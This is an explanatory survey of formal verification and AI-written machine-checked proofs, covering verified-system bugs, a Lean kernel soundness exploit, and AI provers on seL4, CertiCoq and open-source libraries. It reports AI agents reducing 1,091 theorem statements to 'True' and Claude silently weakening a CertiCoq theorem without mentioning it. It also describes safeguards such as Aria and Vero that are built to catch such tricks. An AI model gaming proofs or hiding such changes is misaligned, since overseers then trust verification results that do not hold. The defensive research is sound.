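| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

The shim layer is the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim saved a snapshot of the data every 1,000 events. If a server crashed after erasing the old snapshot but before writing the new one, it lost data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. If the network duplicated an old update, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data.

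One of the 11 bugs crashed code that Rocq had generated from the proved program. A recursive function ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof covered what the function returned, but not how much memory it used.

Two of the tool bugs together made the build tool approve every program, including one that asserted "false". IronFleet's download paired a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup, and the build tool stopped reading the prover's output just before the line that reported the crash. Neither bug was in the part of the verifier that checks proofs.

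IronFleet's specification is a harder case. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so a server has to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. The researchers disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this, and that, as they understood it, the consistency property they had set out to prove did not include handling each request only once. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear.

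Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems do far more and have far more users. The locations of the bugs are more informative than the totals. The prototypes' bugs, like those Csmith found in CompCert, were at the edges of what had been proved.

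AI-written proofs have the same limits. *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) described a bug in Lean's runtime, the unproved C code beneath every Lean program. The bug affected an AI-proved version of the compression library zlib. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it by declaring its contents to be 2^64 − 1 bytes long. The runtime added room for a short header, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program then tried to read the whole declared length into a 23-byte space.

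Even seL4 has a specification that falls short of what its users need. Programmers who use the kernel read its manual, which describes in English what each call does. The seL4 team proved that the C code refines the abstract specification, but Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had proved the abstract specification agrees with the manual. This is especially difficult to prove for calls that wait for another program. A program that asks to receive a signal expects that when the call returns, it has the signal and nothing else it relies on has changed. But the kernel may handle any number of unrelated calls and interrupts before then, and the existing theorems describe one entry into the kernel at a time. By July 2026 Sison's group at UNSW Sydney had almost finished such proofs for a few important cases.

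### Leaks that the model leaves out

seL4's confidentiality proof covers only what its model contains. According to Ge, Yarom and colleagues, in *Time Protection* (2018), it eliminates storage channels, in which one program leaves information in some part of the machine's state for another to read. But the model leaves out how long anything takes.

Suppose program T holds a secret that program S must not obtain. Both use the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that stores recently used data. S first fills the cache with its own data. To send a 1, T reads enough of its own memory to push S's data out, and to send a 0 it does nothing. When S runs again, it times its reads of that data, which are slow if T sent a 1 and fast if T sent a 0. Neither program has accessed the other's memory, and the kernel has done everything its specification requires. The Spectre attacks on ordinary processors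 extract data this way.

The seL4 researchers call their defence time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches. It can't divide the small caches and buffers inside each processor core, so it erases them whenever it switches between programs that it must keep apart. How long the switch takes could also reveal information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

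This works only if the processor lets software erase these buffers or switch them off. Sison reports that the Intel-compatible and Arm processors the group tested had no instruction for erasing many of them, and sometimes no way to switch them off, so some leaks were impossible to close. With researchers at ETH Zürich, the group has since helped develop a RISC-V processor with an instruction that erases everything inside the core and waits until a set time.

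Adding time to the proof has been slow. In 2023, Sison, Buckley and colleagues defined time protection formally in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*. The group then planned to add a running record of every memory address the kernel touches to seL4's abstract specification. According to the slides for Sison's September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, the record changed in more than 125 places, and many existing proofs relied on nothing changing there. After the group repaired some of the breakages, more than 685 remained in the proofs about the abstract specification alone.

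The group now fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance and is proving the invariant that the kernel's references never point outside that set. The proof was still in progress in September. The finished theorem will assume that the hardware erases what its makers say it erases.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was false because it exploited a bug in the Lean kernel. Lean's chief architect explained the bug a week later in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

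The bug was in how the kernel handled nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To process such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler helper type. If the definition included a parameter that the data never used, the parameter disappeared from the helper type and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a nonsensical expression there and get the kernel to accept a proof of "false", from which every statement follows. Lean's normal input language rejects such expressions, so the attack needed a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

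Lean users guard against kernel bugs by running a second checker written by other programmers. The main one, nanoda, checked the neglected parameter. But a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the false proof filled that parameter with an expression the old version wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though the AI model may have seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean's release notes (2026) add that the kernel bug also defeated comparator, the tool for checking a submitted proof against a trusted statement. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "false" on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report.

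Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubted the value of a second checker in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere. Two days later, de Moura reported that a security-focused AI at OpenAI had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker helps if it is up to date and its bugs are in different places from the kernel's.

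Paulson's other argument has held up better. Lean's kernel contains special rules for nested types, whereas Isabelle derives its recursive data types outside the kernel, from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can't make the logic contradictory. The derivation is laborious, and Paulson admits that Isabelle has had kernel bugs too.

Another remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean now includes con-leche, a checker that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. According to the theorem, whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, they all hold under some interpretation in set theory. Since "false" holds under no interpretation, con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

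This proof relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of that kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A bug in Lean's compiler could also make con-leche run incorrectly, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the Rust version refines the original algorithm. A false proof would then have to get past versions built with two different compilers.

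*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the Lean community used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people had worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug when the real proof was too hard. Breitner has not yet seen an agent do this without being asked.

### Reading the statement

Even a perfect checker can't establish what an accepted theorem means. In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four tests for AI-written Lean in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them: whether the formal statement matches the one in words, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

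Computers can do most of the work for the last three tests, although Buzzard had to borrow a 96-core machine to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first test requires a human reader. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of the theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

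A true statement that looks like a different one is more dangerous than a false statement, because it has a proof that will pass. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* includes five small demonstration files in Lean that appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5, all of which compile.

| How the file does it | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Adds 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | The list of axioms used |
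| Leaves a placeholder instead of a proof | The list of axioms used |
| Switches off the kernel's check | Running the kernel again |
| Uses a number system that contains only 0 | Reading the statement |
| Gives "+" a different meaning | Reading the definitions |

The last two are valid proofs of true statements. In a number system with one element, everything equals everything else.

Reading the definitions can be a large job. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. According to the Xena Project, about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that somebody proved it. A careless definition often makes a theorem false, and so impossible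 to prove, but it can also make a theorem trivial, as the one-element number system shows.

The mismatch is often obvious once somebody looks. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers. Buzzard counted 290 with Lean code, and about 38 of those did not state the paper's main theorem in Lean, though OpenAI had not claimed that they did. Artificial Wasteland applied the four tests to the 26 Lean files behind its own website. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

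Translation by AI adds its own errors. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a translation model a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from a condition that can't hold, so the wrong step became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent whose translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but kept the original meaning only 60.5% of the time.

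Programs can have the same problem as theorems. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a widely used database that keeps copies of its data with a protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code, so a proof about it would have been about Raft rather than etcd.

### A correct theorem beside an unchecked argument

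Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a written proof can be wrong even when its Lean version is valid. Mathematicians often publish the two together, and readers assume that Lean has checked the written proof. One of the paper's examples uses the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers wrote a bad proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. They asked ChatGPT to turn this proof into Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result, so the check didn't reveal the error in the written proof.

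Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that people still have to review the written argument if they want to rely on it.

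They also present a theorem that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether a program stops. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a general method but doesn't prevent a careful reader from checking one translation.

The distinction matters less for software than for mathematics. Hardly anyone needs a readable explanation of why a kernel works, so a formal proof that uses an unexpected argument is no worse for the kernel's users, as long as the formal statement matches the manual.

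### The objections of 1979 and 1988

Two articles in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, argued long ago that program proofs could not deliver what their supporters promised.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, look for holes, simplify it and use the result in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are so long and dull. In their example, a programmer feeds a 300-line package into a verifier and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". They also expected the specifications of real programs to be long, complicated and constantly changing.

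The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, regardless of how people vote. Proof checkers have since resolved much of the complaint about length, because nobody has to read the 20,000 lines.

The social part of the argument still holds for definitions. Buzzard trusts the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, because human experts have checked them carefully. The 5,600 lines behind Axiom's theorem have not had that scrutiny, and a kernel cannot replace it. The Lean kernel's reliability also depends a good deal on people who publicly report its bugs, reduce them to small examples and write alternative checkers.

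The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). An algorithm is an abstract object that logic can prove things about, but a running program is a physical process. A proof can show what the program would do on a machine that obeys certain axioms, but only observation can support the claim that a real machine obeys them. Fetzer concluded that proof could never guarantee how a program would perform in the world.

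Ten computer scientists, including Mark Ardis, David Gries and Nancy Leveson, sent the journal an angry letter. They said that Fetzer had attacked a claim verification researchers did not make, since those researchers knew that their proofs were about models. The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, saw the issue as affecting all applied mathematics. An engineer's calculation for a bridge, for example, is about idealised steel but is still worth doing.

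Fetzer was right about the limit, and seL4's developers concede it in their published list of assumptions. Time protection is a clear example, since no theorem about the kernel could have shown that a processor lacked an instruction for erasing its buffers. But a proof can still be useful despite this limit. When it rests on a few stated assumptions, testers know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that concentrated on the boundaries of the proofs, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs the team found.

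### Where more proof helps

More proof can remove many of these errors. Engineers could prove Verdi's snapshot code correct against a model of the disk, or show that a function never exceeds its stack. Each such proof still depends on a model of the disk or the processor, and somebody has to test whether that model is accurate.

Proof can even help find flaws in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could take the counter to any value. The computer derived this consequence, but a person had to recognize that it was absurd. They also wrote a tool that disables pieces of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may be missing something or the disabled code may have been unnecessary, and a developer has to decide which.

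A proof checker cannot settle whether clients are entitled to have each request handled only once, whether a definition matches what mathematicians mean by a group, or whether a chip behaves as its manual describes. People can gather evidence on these questions, but the answers remain matters of judgement.

Mistakes of judgement do less damage than one might expect, because a proof compares two descriptions of the same thing, the code and the specification. A proved component can violate what its users want only if both are wrong in matching ways. IronFleet's programmers left duplicates out of the specification but handled them in the code, and libcrux's running code used the right constant where its specification had the wrong one. This protection depends on the two descriptions being written independently. If one AI model misreads a request and then writes both from that misreading, they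 will agree, and the proof will succeed despite the error.

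## How AI systems write machine-checked proofs

A proof checker rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them, so an AI system can guess at a proof, use the checker's response to correct it, and try again as often as time and computing power allow.

### The propose-and-check loop

A language model starts with a theorem's statement and the definitions and lemmas it may use. It writes a proof, and the checker runs it one step at a time. If a step fails or something remains to be proved at the end, the checker returns an error or the remaining goals. The model then revises the proof and submits it again.

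The table expands a tiny example from *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. The model has to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

| Proof step | Checker's response | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Assume P and Q, and name the two facts HP and HQ | Accepted | Q and P |
| Split the goal into two | Accepted | Q, P |
| Prove Q with HP | Error: HP proves P, not Q | Q, P |
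| Prove Q with HQ (revised step) | Accepted | P |
| Prove P with HP | Accepted | Nothing |

Failed attempts are a normal part of how AI systems write proofs. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes an AI agent that solved 10 of the 12 problems from a famously hard mathematics competition. About half of its attempts to compile a proof produced errors, which it then fixed.

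The model also needs information about why a step failed. Rocq's ordinary error messages don't show which facts and goals the proof had reached, and Rocq stops at the first error. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) added the missing facts and goals to each message and made Rocq temporarily skip a failed branch so that the model also received later errors. The system proved about as many theorems as general coding agents, but cost 49% less than Claude Code and 17% less than Codex when both systems in each comparison used the same model.

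### Invented lemmas and altered theorems

Language models often make things up, including in proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li et al., 2026) describes giving GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a theorem from seL4, which states that swapping two capabilities leaves no references to objects that no longer exist. The human proof has three steps. One model cited a lemma that didn't exist, which produced the error "Undefined fact" in Isabelle. The other model's proof left seven goals unproved.

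Citing a lemma that doesn't exist wastes time but can't produce a false theorem, because the checker rejects any lemma it can't find. An invented name can be useful, since it often resembles a real one. A system built by He and colleagues replaces an unknown name with the real names spelled most like it and retries the step.

Changing the theorem is much more dangerous, because the new proof may be valid. Suppose a model can't prove that a sorting program returns a permutation of its input. If it deletes that requirement, it can prove that the output is in order, and the checker will rightly accept the proof. It could instead add an axiom stating that the program sorts correctly, which reduces the proof to one line.

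AI systems do make such changes. When Wang and colleagues had agents translate CompCert into Lean, the translated code compiled, but the first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove.

Researchers therefore limit what an AI may edit. Aria, the system in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, blocks new axioms and placeholders and checks that the agent hasn't dropped or altered the lemma it was supposed to prove. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written verified software, copies only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh project before grading it. It also screens for a subtler trick that Lean allows, which is to prove something about one function and run a different one.

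These defences protect a statement that somebody has already written, but they don't help if the statement has a loophole. One of the Putnam problems had a loophole in its formal statement, and the agent proved that statement without proving the intended problem. It solved that problem only in a later session.

### From single steps to coding agents

Early AI provers predicted one step at a time. Proverbot9001 (2020) learned from human proofs which step tends to come next, and proved 19.4% of 501 CompCert theorems. COPRA (2024) used a general language model and backtracked when a step didn't lead to a proof. It was tested on 118 of those theorems and proved 48.3% of them, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

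Other systems concentrated on finding useful lemmas. A large project may contain thousands, and a model that hasn't seen the one it needs has to prove it again or find a harder proof. Rango (2025) ranked the available lemmas by how many names they shared with the current goal. It proved 32.0% of 10,396 theorems from CoqStoq, a collection of Rocq projects. Zhou and colleagues point out that this kind of ranking can miss a very general lemma that the proof needs.

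Coding agents such as Claude Code can search a project's files, edit them and run programs, so the model itself chooses which lemmas to read and when to abandon an approach. Aria gave each lemma to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and allowed it up to 30 retries. Its main test was Iris, a framework for proving things about concurrent programs, whose proofs are among the hardest in software verification.

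| Test set | Lemmas | Proved | Proved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of Iris (Rocq) | 4,257 | All | 79.2% |
| Proofs about Rust's standard library (Rocq) | 217 | All | 73% |
| reglang, on regular languages (Rocq) | 318 | All | 75.5% |
| Parts of Iris not yet translated (Lean) | 72 | All | 90.3% |

Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of the reglang lemmas. The study didn't test Aria on CompCert, so Aria can't be compared directly with Proverbot9001 or COPRA. The closest result is from Zhou and colleagues, whose system proved 90.3% of a sample from CoqStoq, which includes CompCert.

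Opus 4.7 may have seen the Iris proofs during training, since they are public. During the experiment, the agent had no access to the internet or to old versions of the files, and most of its proofs differed from the human ones. The 72 Lean lemmas are better evidence because nobody had proved them in Lean before, although Rocq versions existed.

The agent's success also depends on how people have divided up the work. The Rocq version covers the same material as those 72 lemmas in 49 larger ones, and the agent proved only 75.5% of them at the first attempt. In all four tests, people had already chosen the definitions and broken the large theorems into lemmas.

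Agents became useful for writing machine-checked proofs quite suddenly. In 2025 an engineer used Claude Code to formalise about half of an old research paper in Lean, and described the work in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. The engineer was surprised that it worked at all, but thought it had taken longer than doing the job by hand. The worst delays came from rare conceptual mistakes that Lean couldn't detect, which the agent wrote into its comments and later relied on.

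### seL4's theorems

seL4 is a difficult test for general models because its engineers created their own lemmas and proof procedures. Two research groups therefore trained small models on existing seL4 proofs.

He and colleagues used theirs to search for a proof step by step. In each round, the system selects up to five promising states of unfinished proofs, and the model suggests 128 next steps for each, which Isabelle tries. Other tools then discard any resulting state that duplicates another or has a counterexample, since a false goal can't be proved. For one theorem about arithmetic overflow, the model suggested 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicate states, and just over half of the remaining states had counterexamples.

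The system ranks the surviving states by the average log probability the model gave to the steps leading to each one. Multiplying the probabilities instead would favour short paths. Four steps with a probability of 0.8 each have a product of 0.41, which is lower than a single step's 0.5. Averaging ranks the four-step path higher. If the search fails, the system passes the 16 best states to Isabelle's automated solvers.

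This method proved 2,167 theorems, or 77.6% of those tested, while the solvers alone proved 40.3%. But it proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test, which is a better guide than the 77.6% figure to the labour it could save.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoReal, which writes a whole proof at once. It proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%) with up to 256 attempts, and 37% with five attempts.

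The researchers also gave AutoReal the definitions and lemmas that the human proof of each theorem had used. On a subset of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. The system built by He and colleagues didn't get such a list, but it could use the lemmas that seL4's engineers had already stated and proved. Neither result shows that an AI could have verified seL4 from its C code and specification alone, since much of the original work was finding the invariants and intermediate lemmas.

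### A new proof for CertiCoq

The proof for the CertiCoq compiler is a better test of sustained work, because no finished version existed. CertiCoq translates programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. One of its passes names every intermediate result. For example, it turns f(g(x)) into "let y be g(x), let r be f(y), return r".

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, by Zoe Paraskevopoulou, describes how Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, took over the proof of a compiler's naming pass. An earlier attempt by hand had stopped at about 1,200 lines because of its complexity and a lack of time. Human experts had spent several months proving a related pass correct.

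Claude first tried to finish the abandoned proof, but got stuck repeating similar failed attempts. Paraskevopoulou then had it start again, using the finished proof of the related pass as a template. Claude's first version of the main theorem was too weak. The theorem has to hold whatever code comes after the translated piece, so that the results for separate pieces can be combined. Claude corrected the theorem after Paraskevopoulou pointed out the problem.

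The theorem has thirteen cases. Claude sketched each one, left placeholders for the difficult parts, and filled them in later, sometimes working unattended for hours. The finished proof took about 96 hours and has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 in the human proof that served as its template.

Claude had the most trouble with one of the simplest parts. It copied the entire corresponding human proof and tried to fix the errors one by one, but Paraskevopoulou had to correct two steps by hand. Claude could see only the compiler's error messages, not the state of the proof, so it had to recompile the whole file for each small fix.

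Its most worrying mistake concerned programs that never finish. The template proof handled them by showing that if the original program is still running after some number of steps, the translated program must still be running after at least that many. But the naming pass can make a program take fewer steps. Calling one variable with another as its argument takes three steps before translation and two afterwards, by CertiCoq's count, so the template's reasoning fails.

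Claude found this counterexample. But when it first ran into the problem, it removed the bound on the number of steps from the theorem, used zero where a real count belonged, and didn't mention the change. Rocq accepted the weaker theorem, and the change was discovered only during the proof of the top-level theorem. The finished proof covers only programs that eventually stop.

Comparing 96 hours with several months exaggerates the saving, because the human experts had to invent the proof technique that Claude adapted. Nobody recorded how many hours Paraskevopoulou spent supervising. The experiment does show that an agent can adapt a known technique to a new and in some ways harder case while people write very little of the proof.

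### Whole programs and real code changes

In newer benchmarks, people do less of the preparatory work. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in Rust, including an operating system and a memory allocator. These systems use Verus, so the AI only has to supply hints, such as invariants and helper lemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of the tasks.

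Human experts had used helper lemmas in 460 of the tasks. Opus 4.5 completed 92% of these tasks when given the statements of those lemmas and 87% without them. But on the hardest project, a controller that manages clusters of computers, it completed only 41% without the lemmas, at an average cost of $96 per task. AI models also finished 33 proofs that the operating system's developers had not yet completed.

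*Vero* contains 43 projects, each with several modules, and 2,705 specifications in total, all written in advance. One simple specification requires a ledger to show a balance of zero for any newly created account. In the main version of the test, the agent writes the program as well as the proof, and a project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification.

The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects. Ten went unsolved by every agent, with or without a finished program to work from. Ye and colleagues found that the agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of building a library of reusable lemmas. This worked badly for properties that involve several modules. Being free to write the program helped agents on some projects, because they could choose a simpler algorithm that was easier to verify. On harder projects, they rewrote code and broke proofs elsewhere.

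*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects, in which the AI doesn't always get a specification. In one problem, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The formal specification requires the plot's boundary to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch a point.

The researchers modelled the changed code in a language that a verifier can check. They described the unchanged functions around it with axioms and tested those axioms on many inputs. AI auditors judged whether the modelled code matched the Python, so the result isn't a proof about the Python itself.

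| What Claude Opus 4.8 had to work with | Problems solved, judged by hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem description only | 85.0% |
| The description and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The description and the places in the code to change | 88.2% |
| The description, a verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three different verifiers. A correct specification also shows where the code needs changing, but that explains only about a third of the improvement. Writing its own specification didn't help the model. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

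Hidden tests also overstated how many problems the model solved. When an auditor looked for inputs on which the model's unaided fixes behaved differently from the official ones, the share of problems counted as solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. When the model had a correct formal specification and had to prove that its code met it, the share was still about 94%.

### When length stops being the obstacle

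Agents can now write very long proofs. According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, AI proof-writing became largely practical in late 2025. Agents have since written a garbage collector (code that frees memory a program no longer needs) for the programming language OCaml, with a correctness proof of more than 100,000 lines. The resulting C code can replace the garbage collector in OCaml 4.14.0. Agents also wrote a verified implementation of TLS 1.3 that can exchange data with OpenSSL, in more than 100,000 lines of program and proof.

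Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as the news site Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof's 17 million lines of Lean in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

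The second version is more than 200 times shorter than the first, and less than half as long as seL4's original refinement proofs. Line count is therefore a poor measure of how hard a theorem is, and a checker can handle either length. The first version's 17 million lines are not far below Matichuk's forecast of tens of millions of lines of proof for a 100,000-line program, a length that once seemed prohibitive.

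The Riemann hypothesis, however, takes one sentence to state: every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. Mathematicians agreed on that statement long before anyone could prove it. At seL4's ratio of specification to code, a 100,000-line program would need about 56,000 lines of specification, and somebody would have to check that they were right.

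## Proving existing software at scale with AI

The teams behind seL4 and CompCert wrote their programs so that they could prove them correct. Most software was not written this way, and rewriting it all would take too long. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that formal verification is no longer impractical for most real projects. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about ten times the length of the first AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

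### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on inputs it generates partly at random, and reports any that make it crash. To fuzz a library, programmers write short test programs that pass a string of bytes from the fuzzer to some of the library's functions. For a library that reads XML documents, the test might try to read the bytes as a document.

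A fuzz test usually checks only that no input crashes the program, and doesn't contain the right answer for each input. Some tests also contain assertions, which stop the program if a given condition is false.

A fuzzer can try millions of inputs, while the theorem covers all of them up to a certain size. For a test program P, it has this form:

for every input d under 64 MB, P exits normally when run on d

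Claude proved 239 theorems, one for each test program, stating that the program exits normally on every possible input. Rocq's proof checker accepted them. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines exiting normally as finishing without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

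Suppose a program reads messages in which the first byte gives the length of a name and the following bytes contain the name. The program reads the length n and copies the next n bytes. If someone sends a two-byte message whose first byte is 200, the program copies the one remaining byte of the message and then the next 199 bytes in memory, which could include a password.

A proof has to show that every position the program reads lies inside the message. Here the program guarantees only that n is between 0 and 255, which isn't enough to show this. If the programmer adds a check that rejects any n larger than the number of bytes left, the copying step becomes provable. The proof still fails for an empty message, because the program tries to read a first byte that doesn't exist. The theorem is true only if the programmer adds a second check for that case.

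A fuzzer would find both of these mistakes in seconds. Mistakes that survive years of fuzzing appear only on much rarer inputs, such as those that cause the carry that random tests miss in elliptic-curve arithmetic.

### The machine in the theorem

The theorems are about compiled programs rather than C source code. The researchers compiled each test program for RISC-V, together with the library and all other code it needs, into a single file. They stated each theorem about the machine instructions in that program's file, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

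The guarantee holds in a model of a computer that is simpler than most real computers. The table combines the conditions from EconoTimes with the omissions listed in OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

| Condition in the model | What the theorem therefore leaves out |
|---|---|
| A RISC-V processor that behaves as specified | Versions for Intel and Arm processors, and faulty hardware |
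| One thread | Bugs in which threads interfere with each other |
| All code in one file | Programs that load shared libraries when they start |
| A modelled Linux and a fixed amount of memory | Real systems that behave differently from the model |
| Only the functions that the test calls | The rest of the library |

Most users run these libraries on Intel-compatible or Arm processors. The theorem covers the RISC-V version and doesn't apply to their copies, since the compiler produces different instructions for each type of processor. It is still good evidence about those copies, because most errors that let a program read past the end of an array are in the C code and would appear in the RISC-V version too.

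### When a proof fails

An AI may fail to prove a statement because the statement is false or because the proof is too hard to find, and the failed attempt doesn't always show which. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, reports that AI agents sometimes spend days trying to prove something untrue. When its engineers asked for a counterexample instead, the agents often found one immediately.

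If the theorem is false, some input makes the program fail, and the programmer has a bug to fix. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, listed as CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a widely used XML reader. Others were logic errors.

After a fix, Claude could prove the theorem about the corrected program, but this doesn't protect people still running the old one. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and has invited others to check them. It is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe. The 239 theorems are only the successes, so that number alone doesn't show Claude's success rate.

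### What 630,000 lines of proof for cJSON means

cJSON is a small C library for JSON, a common text format for data. The reported figures for its proof are 391 lines of C and some 630,000 lines of Rocq, or about 1,600 lines of proof for each line of code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 23 for seL4, counting its whole original proof and all its C code. If the proof-to-code ratio measured effort, proving that cJSON doesn't crash would be more than 70 times as hard, line for line, as proving that a kernel is correct.

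The two ratios measure different things. The seL4 figure covers proofs about C source code and leaves out the separate, automated check of the machine code. The cJSON proof is about machine code, and the compiled file also contains parts of the standard C library. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a file of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, 630,000 lines of proof would cover about 19,000 instructions, nearly 50 for each of the 391 lines of C. A line of C usually compiles to only a few instructions, so most of the machine code covered by the proof probably doesn't come from those 391 lines.

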